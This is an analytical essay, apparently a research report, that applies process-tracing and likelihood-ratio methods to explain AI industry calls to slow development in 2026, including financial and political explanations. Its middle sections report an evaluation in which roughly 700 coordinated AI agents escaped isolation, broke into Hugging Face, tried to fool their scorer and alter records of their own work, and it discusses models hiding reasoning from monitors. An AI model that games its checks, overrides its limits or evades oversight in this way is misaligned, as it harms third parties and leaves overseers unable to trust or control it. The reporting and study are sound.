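Knowing whether AI development slowed would not explain why industry leaders wanted it to. Nobody can rerun September 2026 without the attack on Hugging Face, or without Anthropic's coming share sale, to see whether Amodei still publishes his essay. Political scientists have the same difficulty with wars and reforms, which also happen only once. Many use process tracing, which means looking for the cause of a single event in detailed evidence such as dates, documents and interviews. It helps to decide beforehand what evidence each possible cause would leave, because afterwards people can fit almost any fact about the AI industry to almost any motive.

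### What needs explaining

Amodei published an essay, three rivals agreed with him within nine hours, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their training, and the public began to pay attention. Each of these events may have a different cause.

An explanation of the essay must give a reason that applied to Amodei and grew stronger around September. His rivals risked less by agreeing with him, and they had their own reasons. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Musk, for instance, sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, so he was agreeing with a major customer. OpenAI's August pause came before the essay, so the essay cannot have caused it. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation made safety concerns mainstream, whether or not it was part of an organised campaign. That could explain the public attention without explaining any delay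 in training.

### Four explanations

We can state each main explanation as a claim that the act would not have happened when it did without a certain pressure. For Amodei, the pressure was technical danger, meaning signs that AI was becoming harder to control. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, points to financial strain, which here includes trouble paying for the race and trouble persuading investors to fund it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* stresses the competitive advantage of holding back rivals. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) mentions growing pressure for better oversight, which suggests a political explanation.

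The words "when it did" rule out any explanation that relies only on a motive Amodei has had for years, because such a motive cannot explain why he acted in September. Either the motive or his circumstances must have changed.

The table sets out what we should expect to find if each pressure was the main cause.

| | Technical danger | Financial strain | Competitive advantage | Political pressure |
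|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after an incident or a worrying test result | After funding becomes scarcer, or before a company needs new investors | When a company has a lead to protect, or a rival is catching up | Before an election or a vote, or after a public outcry |
| Who speaks first | Researchers who work with unreleased models | Investors, lenders and finance chiefs | The company with most to gain from limits | Politicians and campaigners |
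| What they ask for | Time, testing and outside checks, including on themselves | Lower spending by everyone, so that nobody falls behind | Rules that cost rivals more than themselves | Whatever will satisfy critics most cheaply |
| Who pays | The company that slows down, even if others don't follow | Chip makers and builders, who lose orders | Newcomers and open-weight developers | The company, through small, visible concessions |
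| When the pressure eases | Training speeds up once safety tests improve | Training speeds up once money is available, whatever the tests show | Support for limits fades if they stop helping the company | Promises lapse once attention moves on |

Some of these predictions overlap. A company would want rules for its rivals whether it sincerely feared a race or sought an advantage, so a request for such rules does little to show which explanation is right. The last row separates the explanations best, but using it means waiting until one pressure eases while the others remain.

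### Several causes at once

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the slowdown is a safety pause or a strategic retreat. It could be both. Suppose a company delayed a training run because its safety tests looked bad and its budget was tight, and neither reason alone would have been enough. Then the claims that danger caused the delay and that money caused it are both completely true, and it would make no sense to attribute 60% of the delay to danger and 40% to money.

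A delay is harder to explain when bad tests or a tight budget would each have been enough to cause it. Removing only one would have changed nothing, so it would seem that neither caused the delay, even though both pressures were real. The details of the delay can help separate them, because two pressures would rarely lead to a delay of the same length, on the same date, with the same exemptions.

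In *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), Collier mostly treated explanations as competitors, but in a 2019 addendum he endorsed later work by Sherry Zaks on explanations that can both be true. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), Fairfield and Charman prefer to rewrite overlapping explanations so that only one can be true. Their example is presidents who broke their promises on economic policy, either to serve voters' interests or to enrich themselves. They list five possibilities: almost entirely one motive, almost entirely the other, both but mostly one, both but mostly the other, and both about equally. Albergotti's "more about" would then cover the two possibilities in which business mattered more than the models. Somebody still has to define "mostly". For a training delay, "mostly money" might mean that the company would probably have gone ahead if it had had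 more money, but would probably still have delayed if the test results had been better.

### Four tests

Collier sets out four tests, building on categories Stephen Van Evera proposed in 1997. The tests differ in how much we learn when an explanation passes or fails.

A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. That timing slightly supports the financial explanation, but he might have published the essay then even if no sale had been planned.

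An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing proves little. If the Hugging Face attack caused a company to delay training, the people who ordered the delay must have known about the attack when they decided. If they decided before they learned of it, we can rule it out as a cause, but otherwise it remains one possibility among several.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one barely weakens it. For example, a dated internal memo showing that executives postponed a run because it had failed a security review would be strong evidence for the explanation from danger. Companies rarely publish such memos, so not finding one would hardly count against that explanation.

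A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. For example, an evaluator embedded in a company might find that it had the chips, money and political freedom to start on time, that waiting would give it no advantage over its rivals, and that only a failed safety test stopped it. A single piece of evidence is rarely this decisive in social science, so researchers usually combine weaker ones.

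Collier illustrates elimination with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the death of a racehorse trainer. Holmes rules out a stranger, who could not have put opium in the stable boy's dinner, and the trainer himself, who could not have struck his own head so hard. That leaves the horse, which several weak clues also implicate. Elimination is riskier with AI companies, because motives can combine and the list of explanations may be incomplete. Someone who had ruled out money, rivalry and politics might attribute a delay to safety concerns when it was caused by a late delivery of chips.

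The same fact can be a stronger or weaker test depending on what else we know. Suppose a company stops training the day after a failed safety review. The timing is close to a smoking gun for the review being the cause if the company almost never stops training, but only a straw in the wind if it stops every few weeks for maintenance.

### Likelihood ratios

Fairfield and Charman think the four named tests are unnecessary, because evidence differs only in strength. They would ask how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if a particular rival is true. This is the likelihood ratio:

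*P*(evidence | explanation A) / *P*(evidence | explanation B).

Multiplying the odds we gave A against B beforehand by this ratio gives the odds we should hold afterwards.

Suppose a company delays a training run, and an observer thinks danger and money are equally likely to be the main reason. The observer then learns that the company has kept all its chip orders. If there was an 80% chance of this when the reason was danger and a 20% chance when it was money, the observer should multiply the odds of danger by 4. They move from even to 4 to 1, which makes danger 80% likely. A sceptic who accepts the same estimates but started at 1 to 9 moves to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The two still disagree, but they can now see that this is because they started with different odds.

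Suppose the chief executive now announces that the delay was for safety. There is perhaps a 95% chance that an executive would say this if it were true, and perhaps a 90% chance if the company were short of money. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so the first observer's confidence in the safety explanation rises only from 80% to 81%. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating such evidence as "this person said X" rather than as X, so that the calculation accounts for the speaker's incentives.

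The method can go wrong in two ways. One is counting the same evidence more than once. If three newspapers report the chip orders from one source, someone who multiplies by 4 for each report will reach odds of 64 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The other is comparing an explanation only with its denial, rather than with specific rivals. In Fairfield and Charman's example, the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, a company's offer to let in evaluators favours danger over financial strain, which would give the company little reason to make the offer, but hardly favours danger over political pressure, which would give it a good reason.

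Fairfield and Charman warn that any numbers in this kind of research will be somewhat arbitrary. They also set a high standard for decisive evidence, a ratio of about 1,000. A ratio of 4 is noticeable but far lower, and it would take five independent clues of that strength to reach about 1,000.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most of the evidence from September consists of statements. Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues against the view of some economists that listeners should ignore such statements. It imagines a company with a hard job and an easy job, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be bored in the easy job were she able, and overwhelmed in the hard job were she not, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. But if the hard job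 pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from what she says.

So we should ask whether Amodei would want people to believe that AI was dangerous even if it wasn't. He would if he mainly wants rules that hold back competitors, but probably not if he mainly wants customers and investors to trust his product. His interests conflict, as Sally's do in another of Farrell and Rabin's examples. She wants to seem somewhat more able than she is, so listeners can believe a rough claim from her but not an exact one. This is a reason to give Amodei's general warning more weight than his estimate that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months.

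His rivals' agreement deserves less weight, because a company that planned to keep racing would also like its competitors to slow down, and so would endorse pacing as readily as a company that meant it.

Costly signals are acts that would be damaging for someone who did not mean them. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) argued that state leaders can send them in two ways. They can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs in advance, for example by mobilising troops. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023 and added costs that a company pays in instalments and costs it can later recover.

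Amodei's public promise to admit evaluators made it harder for Anthropic to refuse them later. The company can't get back the weeks it lost by delaying pre-training. Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. Its spending on research into how models work internally is partly recoverable, since the research may lead to better products.

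A large cost is not enough to make a signal informative. Let *b* be what a company gains if people believe it cares about safety, *c*ₛ the net cost of the act to a sincere company, and *c*ᵢ the net cost to an insincere one. The act tells them apart only if

*c*ₛ < *b* < *c*ᵢ.

A delay may lose both companies the same revenue, but its net cost is lower for the sincere one because it also values the extra safety. If *b* is larger than both costs, both companies will delay and we can't tell which is sincere. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value when it went public at about $1.5 trillion. If a reputation for safety raised that by 0.1%, it would be worth $1.5 billion, more than the whole Accenture contract, so an insincere company would sign the contract too.

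Some sacrifices are also smaller than they seem. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman said that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026, given concerns about AI safety. But IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a sale could come as early as 2027, so Altman may have given up very little.

### Common errors

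Hot Air argues that we have to understand people's interests before we can understand what they do. That is a reasonable first step, but it isn't enough, because almost any rule for AI will benefit somebody, and people often benefit from things they would have done anyway. The American Conservative, which asks who gains from pacing, also reports that Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to the US Senate in 2023. A lasting interest in regulation may help explain why he favours it, but not why he called for a slowdown in September 2026. Both outlets object that evaluators Amodei favours have financial and family ties to Anthropic. If they do, that is a good reason to choose different evaluators, whatever his motive was.

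It is just as wrong to assume that a claim is false because the speaker gains from it. Alberto thinks that Amodei is mostly honest and that having to satisfy investors doesn't stop him from caring about other things. According to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI had nothing to sell then, so his later commercial interests cannot have created that belief.

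People also mistake sequence for cause. Jon Benton and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the weeks before Amodei's essay, as Sharma recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). NDTV reported that in August Anthropic had raised its own assessment of AI risk from "very low" to "low". The same worry could have caused these events and the essay, or the timing could be chance. If resignations like these came at random, once every two weeks on average, there would be a 63% chance of at least one in any given fortnight. A draft of the essay that changed after Coxon left would be much better evidence than the order of events.

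Finally, people in the same company can disagree and act for different reasons. Benton complained that AI companies were underinvesting in safety while working for one whose chief executive said it put caution over speed. Leaders who endorse the same plan can also differ. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants exemptions from competition law so that companies can coordinate, while Altman sees no need to wait for the exemptions. When a company delays a training run, its security staff may ask for the delay because they are frightened, its finance staff may accept it because it saves money, and its chief executive may approve it because a vote is coming in Congress. To explain the delay, we need to know who proposed it, who could have blocked it, and why they didn't.

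## Testing the explanation from technical danger

Amodei attributed his change of mind to AI's growing role in its own development and to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Danger can explain his essay only if both things happened and he knew enough about them by 12 September to be alarmed. The explanation has to be tested separately for his rivals and for the researchers who resigned, because they had different information and different things to lose.

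### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, to decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to see the models' full abilities.

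Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

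The agents didn't need to attack anyone to get the flags. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every task. But they had found the published description of the test, and they wrote in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, including ways to alter the records of their own work. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had never included a check on how the agents obtained the flags.

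The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products. Amodei agreed that the economic damage was minimal.

He was more worried by how the agents behaved as a group. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The gap between 1,200 and 700 is not a count of refusals, though, because the great majority of agents using the message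 board on the afternoon of 11 July had joined the attack.

METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long transcripts to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it admits that some of its drafting was influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. OpenAI also drew on METR's findings for its own report, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

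Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent the most embarrassing details. It disclosed that one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, and that the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what this meant.

Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026).

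Those incidents are weaker evidence of danger than OpenAI's. Anthropic also traced its three to a mistake in an outside testing environment, so neither company's models had to get past the barriers that OpenAI's agents did. A model that is online by accident might also treat a real system as part of the exercise. But the disclosures make it harder to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as one company's bad luck.

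### AI doing AI research

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August. Anthropic estimated this by reviewing internal work records, including Slack messages, and grading the work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Epoch AI had devised the scale to rate more than sixty research tasks. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky.

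The rise from under 1% to 26% may make the change in Claude's abilities look more sudden than it was. If Claude could already do most of a task in February but needed close direction, that task counted as level 3. A modest improvement could have moved many such tasks to level 4 within a few months.

The 26% also can't account for much acceleration by itself. If we treat it as a share of working time and suppose Claude did all of that work instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. METR estimated a higher overall speedup, 1.9, and attributed most of it to AI. If that is right, much of the gain probably came from work that people and Claude did together.

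OpenAI described its own research similarly in September. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents did so much of it. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening, according to Business Standard.

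In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) worried that AI development was speeding up while one of the main ways of checking models was getting worse. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and communication with people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise some of that communication, which may teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

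Pachocki published this six days before Amodei's essay, so he was not just agreeing with a rival. It also fits the explanation from technical danger, under which researchers who work with unreleased models should be among the first to speak.

Much of the checking at Anthropic already depends on AI, according to the company's figures. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of them. Most of the flagged transcripts may have been harmless, but people at Anthropic would learn of a new kind of misbehaviour only if the automatic systems ranked it near the top.

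Anthropic was more cautious in August about how much AI was speeding up its research than Amodei was in September. In its August risk report, the company said it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

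Four weeks before Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was less alarmed than outside evaluators later were in hindsight. This counts against the idea that the company had been inflating the danger to prepare the public for the essay. It doesn't show that Anthropic is a neutral judge, because a company also has reasons not to announce that it has crossed one of its own warning thresholds.

### What insiders believed and what they risked

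Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to race, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call it fake.

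Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares in the company by leaving two months before he would have received any. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would be worth more if people took his warning as proof of how powerful its products were, but he had just accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. This makes a marketing stunt unlikely. It shows that Coxon meant what he said, though he could still have been wrong. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to.

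Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than they did in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but people who knew the company, including Hubinger, supported Coxon's account of what researchers believed. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is a personal judgement that nobody can test against past cases. He said he thought the risk from current models was low. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, and that he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align such a system.

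Joe Benton, whom some news reports call Jon, had left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he blamed competition for the companies' underinvestment in safety, and thought Anthropic was partly lucky to have avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's. He vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, who had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. Benton was about to join METR, which Amodei named as an example of an embedded evaluator, so the policies Benton recommended would give his next employer more influence. But it seems unlikely that he left a leading AI company for that reason.

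These statements are good evidence that senior researchers sincerely feared AI, but weaker evidence of why the alarm came in September. Hubinger had been worried for years, and he was replying to Coxon. Benton wrote that he had meant to explain his departure later but decided to do it that week because of Coxon's resignation. Coxon's decision to resign therefore accounts for the timing of all three statements, much as one person's action can prompt others to act in Granovetter's model.

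### Which worries came before the incidents

People at the AI companies had worried about self-improving AI before the summer, but some had also welcomed it. Fortune (2025) reports that in June 2025 Altman described researchers using AI to build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He looked forward to doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. This same loop of AI improving AI worried Amodei in 2026, so knowing about it was not enough to make a leader want to slow down.

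Part of Amodei's concern predates the incidents he cited in September. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that he had said at Davos that AI progress was too fast and had called for regulation to make industry leaders slow down. That is hard to reconcile with his January essay, which called a substantial slowdown untenable, though he may have wanted one while thinking it impossible. His company had also shown concern before September, asking in June for the option to slow or pause.

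By contrast, his fear that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet came after the attack on Hugging Face and drew directly on it. His argument that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it also came afterward and drew directly on the attack.

The table compares when some of the evidence arose with when the public learned about it. The entries for January and for RubyGems, a software repository, come from Rai (2026), *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*.

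| When | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system during a test | 9 September |
| May | OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems | 11 September |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | By 26 August |
| July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
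| August | Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research | 17 September |

The events were spread over eight months, but the public learned of most of them within about three weeks. The danger had been building since at least January, but to someone following the news it would have seemed to appear suddenly in September.

The timing is less clear for Amodei himself. He published his essay 53 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. Between the two, in August, Anthropic was saying that it did not need to slow down, so the first reports of the attack can't have been enough to change the company's position. The detailed reports of 26 August, which described how the agents had organised themselves and tried to cheat, came 17 days before the essay and could have convinced him. But Coxon's post came four days before the essay, and Axios counted more than 115 million views for it by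 the following day. Amodei could have been responding to the detailed reports, the post or both.

Danger explains what OpenAI did in August much better than it explains what its chief executive said in September. OpenAI paused some training, isolated the model most responsible for the attack, and moved staff to security and safety work. Each step addressed a fault its investigators had found, and OpenAI says the work was costly and delayed its research.

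### Why earlier warnings had less effect

Researchers had been leaving AI companies with warnings for years. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's resignation with four earlier episodes and finds that none produced such a quick response from both political parties. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

The closest comparison is with Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safety team in February with a warning that the world was in peril. He and Coxon had worked for the same company and both complained about the pressures on it. But Sharma also worried about bioterrorism and about dangers unrelated to AI, so his message was less focused. At least in the accounts of the two departures, no senior colleague publicly backed him as Hubinger backed Coxon. When Sharma left, nobody could yet cite a case of a swarm of agents breaking into another company.

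Connor Martin argues similarly in Homeland Security News Wire that the attack on Hugging Face differed from earlier scares because OpenAI effectively lost control of its own technology, which then concealed what it was doing. Before that, people mostly had to imagine such systems. Even so, an incident needed publicity to have much effect. The Decoder reported in July that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions across all the major AI companies. Those cases caused far less alarm than there was in September.

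Between February and September, Anthropic had also moved closer to selling shares and the midterm elections had drawn nearer, so the comparison between Sharma and Coxon can't show that the attack alone made people listen.

### Careless engineering

Huang treats incidents like this one as faults that engineers can fix, and OpenAI's findings largely support him. The company had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the test, and it says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

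Carelessness explains why the agents got so far, but not why they tried. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed its systems for ways to cheat, and communicated without permission, over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had rewarded some of this probing. This is a problem with how developers produce capable agents, so closing the gap that the agents used isn't enough to fix it.

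A hundredfold reduction also matters less when companies run agents in huge numbers. If the reduction had applied directly to this attack, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700. Seven agents would have achieved less, but one agent was enough to start the message board. Pachocki says the other safeguard, reading the models' reasoning, is becoming less dependable.

The objection still weakens the case for pacing. Better engineering would probably have prevented this attack, so the attack supports strict isolation and monitoring more directly than it supports slower progress. It supports pacing only if companies can't make such fixes quickly enough while developing AI at their current speed. There is some support for this in OpenAI's experience, since another of its research models got online in September, even after the company's August pause.

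### Exaggerated extrapolation

Amodei forecast that a swarm might be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months and said it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he didn't show how he arrived at either estimate. The real swarm was capable, but its agents disrupted one another's work, and hundreds of them spent days on a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

Amodei's forecast assumes that future agents will be more capable but about as misaligned as the ones in July. That assumption is open to question, because Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. If alignment keeps improving along with capability, the forecast is too gloomy. But a better-aligned agent is not necessarily safer if it can also do far more damage. Astra reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI defines as "critical",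 and Pachocki warned that alignment might not keep ahead of capability.

It is just as easy to read too much into the figures on automated research. If Claude led exactly 1% of Anthropic's research in February and 26% in August, a straight line through those points reaches 51% by the following February. An S-shaped curve, which people often use to model the spread of a new technology, reaches about 92%. Two measurements aren't enough to show which is closer, and progress could also stall if the remaining work is harder.

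Critics are right that the most frightening dates are guesses. But the case for worrying about acceleration doesn't depend on them, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had already sped up. People can reasonably want more time to deal with that without believing a catastrophe is a year away.

### Distraction from present harms

AI is already hurting people, and talk of extinction can draw attention away from them. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million after finding that AI-driven features had harmed children's mental health. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) covers that case in the same entry as the hack by Meta's model. The hack did far less obvious harm to people, but it was the kind of event that contributed to the debate over pacing.

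Slowing frontier AI development would do little for those children, because the features that harmed them don't depend on the newest models. Some measures proposed alongside pacing, such as independent testing and compulsory incident reports, could help with both kinds of harm if lawmakers wrote them broadly enough.

Distraction is a poor explanation of why AI companies talked about catastrophe. If they did so to avoid scrutiny of present harms, Meta had an excellent reason to join in that summer, but Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

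### What danger leaves unexplained

Zuckerberg's opposition is also hard to explain by danger alone. Meta had an incident similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's and could read the same reports, but it reached a different conclusion. Huang and Trump could read them too, and Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Evidence of danger persuaded some people and not others, and their interests or prior beliefs must account for much of the difference.

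Technical danger also does not explain why Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace on the same Saturday, more than seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

The hardest thing to explain by danger alone is that the companies most worried about the technology kept working on it. Pachocki did not think the research community should collectively greatly accelerate AI research, at least in the short term. In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

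## Testing the explanation from financial strain

A company that sees no way to leave the race may still want everyone in it to slow down for reasons unrelated to safety. New models cost billions of dollars and soon go out of date. Some critics think the AI companies were running short of money in September and needed a respectable reason to spend less. Others make the milder claim that a slower pace would be good for business. The accounts Anthropic published before selling shares are strong evidence that it was not short of money, but the milder claim is harder to dismiss.

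### How a slower pace could pay

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how little time a company may have to earn back what it spent on a model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the arrival of GPT-5.2 in December. The computing power to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. But OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. At a gross profit of half a billion dollars a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn that back, but it replaced GPT-5 after four. By then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5.

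These figures are rough, because nobody can say exactly which research belongs to which model, and some of the work on GPT-5 will also have helped its successors. Altman and Amodei have both argued that each model pays for itself, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, more expensive one. Dubach objects in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that a model may not pay for itself if open-weight models catch up within about six months. On either view, whether a model pays for itself depends heavily on how long it can earn money before a better one replaces it.

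Suppose every model costs $5 billion to develop and earns a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, as GPT-5 roughly did.

| | New model every 6 months | New model every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit per model | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Profit or loss per model after development | −$2 billion | +$1 billion |
| Models developed in two years | 4 | 2 |
| Profit or loss over two years | −$8 billion | +$2 billion |

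The example leaves out the reason companies replace their models, which is that they expect the new one to earn more. Let *D* be the cost of developing a replacement, *n* its monthly gross profit, and *o* what the old model would have earned each month if it had stayed on sale. Replacing the old model after six months pays for itself within the year only if

6 × (*n* − *o*) > *D*.

If *D* is $5 billion, the new model has to earn at least $0.83 billion a month more than the old one would have. If all companies slow down together and the old model keeps earning $0.5 billion a month, the new one must earn at least $1.33 billion. If rivals carry on and the old model's profit falls to $0.1 billion, the new one needs to earn only $0.93 billion. A company that cares only about money would therefore rather slow down with its rivals than alone, and so would a company that fears a dangerous race.

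Cheap competitors make it harder to keep selling an old model. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If prices fell at the same rate, the same performance would cost almost three quarters less after six months. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* says last year's capability is "trending toward free" while this year's stays expensive. The owner of an old model can cut its own costs too, but the large profits go to companies with new models.

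Dean Ball, who helped design Trump's AI strategy and now works at OpenAI, thinks cheap open-weight models slow the frontier because they reduce the incentive to pay for the next training run, according to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026). If he is right, financial incentives could slow AI development even if nobody asked for a slowdown. But Willison (2026) quotes him arguing in June that companies earn back their training costs in the few months after a release, so "every week of delay" hurts them.

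Ball was objecting to government limits on access to finished models. Delaying a model's release shortens the time in which it can earn money, while the delay in the table, which postpones training its successor, lengthens that time. Amodei's principles for a law would let regulators impose both kinds of delay, so the law could cost Anthropic money as well as save it money.

### Suppliers and lenders

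In the two-year example, the developer is $10 billion better off with fewer models because it spends $10 billion less on development. Most of that money would have gone to chip makers and the owners of data centres, so they lose roughly what the developer gains.

Lenders have a similar interest once they have lent. Companies such as CoreWeave borrow to buy chips, rent them out to AI developers and repay the debt from the rent. If developers need fewer chips than expected, the rent may not cover the payments. A lender gets back at most the agreed sum with interest, so it gains little if AI does very well and can lose a lot if demand falls short. A lender that has already financed a data centre therefore wants it full, though one considering a new loan might welcome less building.

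Some companies could both gain and lose from slower development. Amazon owns about 9% of Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Slower development might make Amazon's stake more valuable and its data centres less valuable. The AI industry therefore had no single financial interest in pacing.

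Anthropic would save less by slowing down than the simple example suggests, because it has already committed to paying for most of its computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if a supplier seriously breaks its contract. The main exception is a deal with Musk's SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

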